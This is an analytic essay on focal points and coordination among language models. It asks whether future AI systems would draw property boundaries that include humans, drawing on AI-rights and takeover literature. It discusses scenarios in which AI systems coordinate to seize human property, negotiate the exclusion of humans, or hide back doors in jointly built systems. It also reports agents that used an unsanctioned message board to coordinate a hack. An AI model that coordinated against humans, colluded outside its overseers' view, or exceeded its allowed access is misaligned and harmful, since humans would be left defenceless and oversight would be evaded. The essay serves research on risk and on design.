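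Most models did well in games where the players only had to match. Results varied much more in the battle of the sexes, in which each player prefers a different match. One version has payoffs in the same 3-to-2 ratio as the river and the ridge, so the players again match 48% of the time in the random equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues scored that result 0, a perfect result 1 and the worst possible result −1. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this game and two others, which with these payoffs would mean matching 72% to 79% of the time. Copies of Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, scored −0.88, which would mean matching about 6% of the time.

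Games in which the players had to choose different actions were even harder for several of the small models. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, which helps them meet in one place but not divide two roles. Players in Myerson's game of rival claimants also need to choose different actions, but two identical claimants would both claim the land or both leave it.

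The experimenters labeled the copies Player 1 and Player 2 when querying them, so the copies could have used the rule "choose whatever Player 1 prefers". People seemed to use a rule like that in the 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues. The two commercial models were much better at dividing roles than the small ones, but among the open-weight models, size didn't predict success. Results were weaker in games between teams, which the commercial models didn't play. When those games offered three actions, almost every score fell below the baseline.

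Repetition helps somewhat. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models playing the battle of the sexes over several rounds gradually matched more often, but results fell sharply when the prompts gave them selfish personalities. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly over ten rounds when it couldn't send messages and declined slightly when it could, though this finding comes from a small number of runs.

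*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. In one of its 38 games, two players each demand a share of a sum, as in Crawford's example. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%. Two such players would never demand more than the total between them, but they would leave 18% to 36% of it unclaimed, rather like the players in the human experiments who were too modest to take the disc next to them.

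Affonso also measured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, while coordination scores stayed between 0.62 and 0.85. A model's cooperation rate didn't predict how much it demanded when bargaining. Results for one generation of models may also not hold for the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

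### Conventions in populations of models

Two models that fail to match on the first try may still reach a convention if they keep playing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired copies of a model at random within a population of 24. Each copy in a pair named one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the copy's last five games but no mention of a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

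The letters were equally good choices, but the copies settled on some far more often than others, even when the model had at first chosen them all about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Before any play, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a mismatch, a copy of the model almost always switched letters.

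The asymmetry appeared in the third game. A copy that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q 45% of the time. A copy that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. An unbiased model would give the same figure in both cases. Copies therefore became slightly more likely to play M, their partners encountered M more often, and M's advantage grew until every copy played it.

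Asking a model on its own what it prefers isn't enough to predict what a group of its copies will choose. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction could strengthen an initial preference, create one or reverse it. Four models were almost equally undecided between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Larger populations were also more predictable. Past a certain size, which ranged from two copies to about 10,000, every population of the same model that reached agreement chose the same word.

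Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these populations invented anything. They showed the game to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. The models might therefore just be reproducing published research from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models treated the game as having only two players. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, the population would have stayed divided among several letters. A player also can't tell which letter will win just from knowing the game.

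The reply is convincing about which convention emerges, but less convincing about whether models would coordinate in a situation nobody has written about. Where the behaviour comes from matters less for focal points, because people also learn what stands out from their surroundings. Someone who chooses Grand Central after reading Schelling will still meet a partner who has read him too.

A few players who consistently break a naming convention can overturn it, even though nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added model copies that always used the losing letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. One Llama population abandoned the weaker letter without any added copies.

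In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 players, using choice probabilities extracted from four older models, and varied who could interact with whom. In the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, a group that refused to switch could overturn a typical convention with 3% of the population if its members were the best-connected players, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they were the least connected. The network also occasionally changed which convention won. With GPT-4o's probabilities, "she" beat "he" when everyone could meet everyone, but "he" usually won when each player had only four partners.

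Each of these populations consisted of copies of a single model, and every convention rewarded all the copies equally. The experiments show that models can settle on an arbitrary rule, and how easily that rule can change, but they don't show whether two kinds of model would adopt a rule that favoured one of them.

### Maps, and who is playing

Aharon and colleagues gave models real maps and asked them to locate lost hikers. For each of 65 past incidents, a model saw the terrain, trails, streams and roads around the place where the search began, and predicted where searchers had found the hiker. The best of four prompts about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a landmark, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing where the hiker was, so a search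 team couldn't know in advance when to use the prompt.

A closer test of Schelling's argument would give two models the same map and ask each to mark the line where its forces will stop, as he asked his acquaintances to do. In this experiment, no one was dividing the land, and a lost hiker isn't necessarily trying to be where others will look.

The games also specify the parties in advance. In the Bargaining Table, every disc goes to one of two players, both named in the instructions. There is no third player who already holds some of the discs and whom the other two could exclude from the division.

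## Boundaries that include humans, tested as focal points for AI systems

Suppose a third player joined the Bargaining Table, already holding a third of the discs but unable to penalize the others for taking them. The other two would have to decide whether those discs were theirs to divide. Several powerful AI systems may one day face a similar decision about humans. Each would have to decide whom to leave unharmed and whose property not to take, while guessing what the other systems would do and knowing that humans could do little to retaliate.

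A human-inclusive boundary puts humans among those whom AI systems leave alone. Nobody has observed powerful AI systems drawing such a boundary, so any claim about where they would draw one is inferred from evidence about people, governments and much weaker models.

A simple game shows how a boundary that includes humans could hold. Two AI systems each choose whether to respect the property of all current owners or only that of other AI systems. If both respect all owners, each gets 100 from an economy with reliable contracts and titles. If both exclude humans and divide what humans own, each gets 110. If they choose different lines, they clash over the seized property and each gets 40. Both lines are equilibria, although both systems would be better off excluding humans together. Each should respect humans if it is more than about 54% sure that the other will. If respect for all owners is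 focal, it protects humans who can't protect themselves, because an AI system that excluded them would risk a clash with the other.

Respect for humans is an equilibrium only if robbing them leads to that clash. If one system can rob humans and the other doesn't care, the first gains by robbing them no matter what the other does, and salience can't make respect for humans an equilibrium.

### Six tests from the border evidence

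The evidence about borders suggests six things to check in any proposed line:

- Every party can recognize it, as two armies can recognize a river.
- It has only one location. The highest peaks that divide the waters failed this test in Patagonia.
- It is already in use, as provincial boundaries are when a state breaks up.
- Redrawing it is costly, because courts, trade and habits have grown up around it.
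- It has no strong rival, unlike either of the colonial lines that Ecuador and Peru claimed.
- It is an equilibrium for whoever is able to break it.

A line can do badly on one or two of the first five tests and still hold, but it won't hold if it fails the last. The table applies the tests to five candidates, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Who is protected | Recognizable | One location | In use | Costly to redraw | Strongest rival | Equilibrium for the strong |
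|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holders of recorded legal rights | Yes, from registers | Mostly | Yes, but AI systems hold no rights yet | Yes, if AI systems come to rely on the same records | AI systems only | If robbing one holder alarms the others |
| All biological humans | Yes | Nearly | Yes, among humans | Not for AI systems | AI systems only | Only if AI systems have some other reason to want it |
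| All sentient beings | No agreed test | No | Barely | No | All biological humans | Doubtful |
| All agents able to bargain or retaliate | Partly, by dealing with them | No, it is a matter of degree | Roughly, among states | It shifts with power | AI systems only | Yes, but humans may fall outside |
| AI systems only | Yes, at first | Blurred by uploads and mixed firms | No | Not yet | Recorded legal rights | If weaker systems don't fear being next |

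### Present holders of recorded legal rights

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, proposed relying on law shared by humans and robots. He compared living among capable robots with emigrating to another country. An emigrant wants neighbours who trade fairly and don't steal, and has little reason to care how they answer surveys about their values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans are more like retirees abroad, who have few skills to sell and so depend on the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could prosper if robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

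That condition is the hard part, because robots might prefer two laws. Trade gives them one reason to keep a single law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) first models present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. In this model, humans and AI systems each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

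Salib and Goldstein would change this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since the loser might have no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce small trades, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and they stay at peace, each side will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades.

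The model ignores discounting. A footnote suggests that including it would generally just mean more trades, but more trades may not be enough. If each trade counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. The number of trades per year matters more. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, 167 trades a year would be enough, because 167 × 3 / 0.1 = 5,010.

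Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in their model, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If peace is worth 5,001 in total, a side should keep the peace only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will. If peace is worth 9,000, it needs to be only 20% sure. Trade makes peace much easier to choose, but each side still has to expect peace from the other.

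Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every job. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay humans to maintain its servers, because doing the maintenance itself would use computing time it could spend on primes. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it just by staying alive, and it does better by taking the power supply and letting them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal does little good once AI systems no longer gain from trading with humans.

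In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, describes secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. His example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win a war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because a total seizure would make every other owner wonder who was next. He argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone, even if humans did no work and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

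In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objects that Alaskans are much like other Americans and do useful work. Assadi's main historical evidence has the same limitation. Assadi says Russian industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the economy needed, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if AI systems robbed people who produced nothing.

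Recorded rights still do well on several of the tests. A title in a land register has one holder, and anyone who can read the register can identify them. Corporations also provide a precedent, since they already own property and make contracts without being human. Admitting AI systems would extend an existing line, much as an old provincial boundary can become a national one without moving.

At present, though, AI systems fall outside this boundary. A system that the law treats as an object owns nothing it could lose, so it has little reason to defend the register of who owns what. Assadi argues that denying AI systems rights would make "AI systems against humans" a conspicuous division. He compares this to slave revolts, such as the one in Haiti, where the first emperor ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

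Firms with both human and AI owners would probably strengthen a boundary that includes humans. Suppose AI systems own 60% of a company, a human pension fund owns the rest, and a human manager runs it with AI staff. The register lists the company as the owner of its buildings. AI systems that wanted to exclude humans would first have to decide whether this company, and each of thousands of others, counts as human. Each mixed firm would also give some AI system an interest in upholding a human's ownership rights.

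Recorded property rights don't fully protect people, even if everybody respects them. Many people live on land that no register lists in their name, and people who own nothing mainly need protection for their bodies. AI systems that controlled the legislature could also ruin human owners lawfully. If they set the tax on every plot at what a data centre could earn there, most homeowners would soon have to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax foreigners and foreign companies into ruin, even though neither can vote, because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. AI systems would have this reason to spare humans only while humans had something to offer them.

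### All biological humans

"Human" is probably the most recognizable category on the list, and it appears constantly in human law and writing. But a rule against killing humans doesn't protect AI systems, so if one system broke it, the others would have no reason to feel threatened. If a system stole a registered title instead, any other system with a title might worry about losing its own.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, finds a similar asymmetry in wars between AI systems and humans. Schelling had asked whether a side could respond to a broken limit by breaking the same limit itself. A government spares enemy civilians partly because the enemy could attack its own, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, while a side that fights without limits against a restrained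 enemy gets 0.3. Each side should therefore show restraint only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will, and Goldstein doubts that the usual focal points would exist to provide that confidence.

Uploads, which are detailed computer copies of particular people's brains, would blur the biological line. Nobody can make one yet. When Hanson asked his students what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges, but Filan says he would count a digital emulation of a human as human. People who know that uploads are coming would therefore disagree about where the line runs, and AI systems trained on what people write might disagree too.

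Suppose Alice owns a house, a company uploads her mind, and she survives the procedure. The house is still registered to "Alice", but two minds now have a claim to the name. Legislators could decide in advance that the biological Alice keeps the house until she signs it over. That rule is arbitrary, but it is easy to apply, and both Alices would be worse off fighting over the house than following it.

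AI systems raise the problem on a larger scale because they are easy to copy. If every mind gets an equal share, a system can increase its total share by copying itself a thousand times. Recorded rights avoid this if a new copy owns nothing until an existing owner transfers something to it. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce without oversight, since coordinated copies could upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as one AI system, which Salib discussed separately in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

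### Sentient beings, boundaries and bargainers

A line around all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel, would include humans and many animals. It might also include some AI systems, which would give those systems a reason to support it. But no agreed test for feeling exists, so two AI systems with different theories of consciousness would draw different lines. Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on human safety instead, partly to avoid unsolved problems in ethics and neuroscience.

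In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the researcher Andrew Critch argues that game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of the boundaries of living systems, such as a cell membrane or a person's skin. Standard games list the players in advance, so they can't explain who counts as a player. In a comment under his essay *Acausal normalcy*, Critch adds that combining everyone's preferences into one goal requires first assuming some rule about where one being ends and the next begins.

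In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch imagines civilizations that can't communicate but can reason about each other, and so form a kind of society with shared norms. He argues that what they have in common creates a focal point for what they agree is desirable. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* supports him with a game-theoretic argument that boundaries tend to last because keeping them benefits individuals.

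If respect for boundaries is as widespread as Critch expects, AI systems that had never discussed humans could still each expect the others to leave humans alone. His argument better supports the claim that some boundary norm will exist than the claim that it will cover humans. People don't respect the membranes of bacteria or the edges of forests. An AI system that learned what is normal by watching humans could conclude that strong beings respect each other's boundaries but not those of weaker beings, such as chickens.

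A line around agents able to bargain or retaliate combines two criteria that could come to include different agents. Almost any adult human can make a promise and keep it. Assadi cites Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, and AI systems can talk to humans. A line based on the ability to make agreements therefore includes humans and probably will continue to. If the line is instead based on the ability to hurt AI systems, humans may be inside it today and outside it later. This second version is close to an equilibrium by definition, because it protects only those who are dangerous to attack, but it has no fixed location, since power comes in degrees and changes every year.

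### AI systems only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect AI systems to leave humans out of any agreement. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is unclear whether there will be several comparable AI systems. If there are, they argue, two of them can agree to respect each other's things without pretending that humans own most of the Earth. They also argue that a system that robbed humans would not seem like a thief to the others, just as nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from his hen.

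They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Humans would soon hold the power, though nobody can say how or when the arrangement would end. In the terms used for borders, the mice's legal title is perfectly salient but isn't an equilibrium.

What historians call the standard of civilization is a test case in which all the parties were human. In the nineteenth century, European governments followed rules with one another about treaties, ambassadors and territory, but their lawyers held that only "civilized" states could claim the full benefit of these rules. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer sorted humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples and gave each a different degree of recognition. No African ruler had a seat at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85.

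This is strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. Over the next thirty years, European powers took most of Africa without any two of them going to war with each other over it. France did not conclude from Britain's conquests that Britain would stop respecting French title to Marseille. American slavery also supports their view. For generations, slaveholders' titles to land were secure in a country where the people they enslaved could own almost nothing.

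Some outsiders did better. Japan had to accept foreign courts on its soil in the 1850s, but it then wrote new legal codes on European models, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts there. Japan was also building a modern army and navy, so it is hard to say whether the legal codes or the military mattered more. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and European governments then negotiated borders with it. Siam could not have beaten Britain or France, but in 1896 the two agreed to leave its central region alone as a buffer between their colonies. Siam did lose a good deal of other land.

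Siam is the most encouraging case for humans. It was weak, and it survived partly because two strong powers each feared what would happen if the other took it. Rival AI systems might similarly leave human holdings alone to avoid fighting over them. The analogy is loose, since Siam also had a capable government that negotiated for itself.

Assadi argues that conquerors usually don't take everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, for example, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But Indian farmers and merchants paid taxes and produced goods, so the example supports Salib and Goldstein, whose argument depends on humans being useful, more than it supports Assadi.

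His clearest case of settlers seizing everything is Tasmania, where they found a small population with very little technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He infers that humans are in most danger if a separate, extremely powerful society of AI systems suddenly meets human society, and in less danger if many kinds of AI system gradually join organizations that include humans.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, who describes their removal from the American South as a departure from an earlier policy and says it hurt the United States by making other tribes distrust its promises. The Cherokee had treaties, a written constitution and a newspaper, and they won a Supreme Court case in 1832, but the army still expelled most of them in 1838. Their rights were on record and confirmed by a court, but the people who wanted the land did not depend on the Cherokee for their own titles.

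### If excluding humans costs the strong nothing

A focal point can't protect a party that the strong can exclude without losing anything. A critic can therefore grant that human ownership is conspicuous and still argue that it will fail. The critic is right if AI systems would lose nothing by excluding humans, so the dispute is about what they would lose.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* partly accepts Hanson's claim that law could protect people from far more capable machines, though its writer had once doubted it. The essay begins with the obvious calculation that taking a human's property is worthwhile if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is more than the human could produce with it. This calculation leaves out what other owners learn from a seizure, which Assadi relies on.

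In the interview with Filan, Assadi imagines three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, ranked from least to most able, with humans weaker than all of them. The A systems see the others considering a seizure of human property and realize that their own would be next. Filan replies that the A systems still do useful work, so the others could draw the line between the useful and the useless. Assadi answers that the A systems will also become useless one day, while still owning what they have saved, so they have as much to fear from a rule against useless owners as anyone who plans to retire.

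How much they have to fear depends on how soon they expect to become obsolete. Suppose an A system owns 100 and would gain 5 from its share of human property. It expects to be obsolete in two years, and its discount factor is 0.9 a year. Losing everything then counts as a loss of 81 now, so it should leave humans alone if it thinks seizing their property would raise its own risk of that loss by more than about 6 percentage points. If it expects to stay useful for twenty years, the same loss counts as only about 12, and the seizure would have to raise the risk by about 41 points to deter it. Assadi's argument therefore works best if AI systems replace one another quickly and humans own only a small part of the total, because there is then less to gain from robbing them.

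But robbing humans may not raise the risk. A seizure of human property would fit two rules equally well, "take from the useless" and "take from humans". The A systems should resist if they think the others are following the first rule, but they can safely join in if they think it is the second, like the farmer collecting eggs. Salience matters here too, because what the A systems expect depends on how they and the others sort owners into kinds. The colonial powers sorted owners into civilized and uncivilized, and evidently felt safe taking from the uncivilized.

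Humans could also do some damage themselves. Assadi notes that insurgents often do serious damage to opponents they can't defeat, and Filan adds that the more valuable the AI systems' property is, the more there is to destroy. In the game at the start of this section, if sabotage reduced each system's payoff from excluding humans by 15, from 110 to 95, respecting humans would be the better equilibrium for both. Filan also grants that AI systems might be much better at security, in which case humans could do very little damage.

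None of these replies works against a single AI system that can defeat all the others, because it would have nobody to coordinate with and so no reason to follow a focal point. Assadi considers this unlikely because his personal estimate of the chance of a runaway cycle of AI systems improving their own software is only 5–10%.

### If the AI systems can talk

Schelling's argument is strongest when the parties can't negotiate, but AI systems may be able to exchange messages easily. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR in August, describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face.

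Letting AI systems talk to each other could be bad for humans. In the game at the start of this section, two systems that can't talk might both respect human owners because that is the familiar line. If they can talk, one can propose excluding humans, which gives each of them 110 instead of 100. In the bargaining table experiments, once players could negotiate, closeness only settled ties, and human ownership might likewise only settle ties among AI systems.

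AI systems that agreed to exclude humans would then have to agree on how to divide what they took. They could divide it equally, by computing power, or by who got there first, and each rule would favour a different system. Keeping existing property titles avoids this dispute. But the prospect of a dispute only makes exclusion harder, and European governments divided Africa despite years of haggling over where their borders ran.

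The systems would also have to trust one another. A system that plans to cheat will make the same promises as one that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to solve this by inspecting each other's minds, by redesigning themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or by jointly building a third system that both trust. Humans could not take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

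Assadi doubts that these methods would work that well. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built system. Less capable AI systems might not be able to check the design, which would put them in about the same position as humans. If he is right, AI systems that can talk to each other will still rely partly on each other's past behavior, and a record of respecting titles will have some value. But if inspection works, an AI system could learn directly that its partners rob only humans, and Assadi's main reason for restraint would disappear.

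### What designers could change

Developers choose a model's training data, which influences what stands out to it. Experiments with language models suggest that a shared cultural description can help different models match each other's choices. Developers could use data and training that make existing ownership the obvious default in any division. Nobody has tested whether this would affect what a system does when it could gain by ignoring the default. The data also contain long accounts of conquest, which show how the strong can keep rules among themselves.

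Legislators could change the register by letting some AI systems own property, requiring each copy of a system to have its own entry, and settling in advance what happens to an uploaded person's house. Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AI systems the rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, because each right could let them gain power quickly or unobserved. But the more rights a government withholds, the less an AI system has to lose if the register fails.

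Companies could keep humans involved in transactions, but if a human only has to approve a payment, AI systems can drop that step without losing anything. Humans who own the land under a data centre or shares in most AI-run firms would be harder to remove, because other contracts and loans would depend on their ownership. AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so Assadi expects them to work alongside humans for a long time and build up property under human law.

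Goldstein would try to create missing symmetries by separating civilian from military AI systems, giving AI systems bodies, or offering them a territory such as Antarctica. A border around an AI state would be easy to recognize and might keep a war limited, but it would also make "AI systems only" a more conspicuous line. Firms that mix humans and AI systems would blur that line. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems national identities within human states, which fits better with such mixing.

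Designers have much less control over the payoffs. They can't decide whether energy or chips will be scarcer in fifty years, although Salib and Goldstein's case for human labour may depend on the answer. A careful developer can't control how other companies train their systems, and its own systems may one day design their successors. A legislature can open a property register to AI systems in a single vote, but it can't give the new entries the decades of lending, building and inheritance that make an old title disruptive to ignore.
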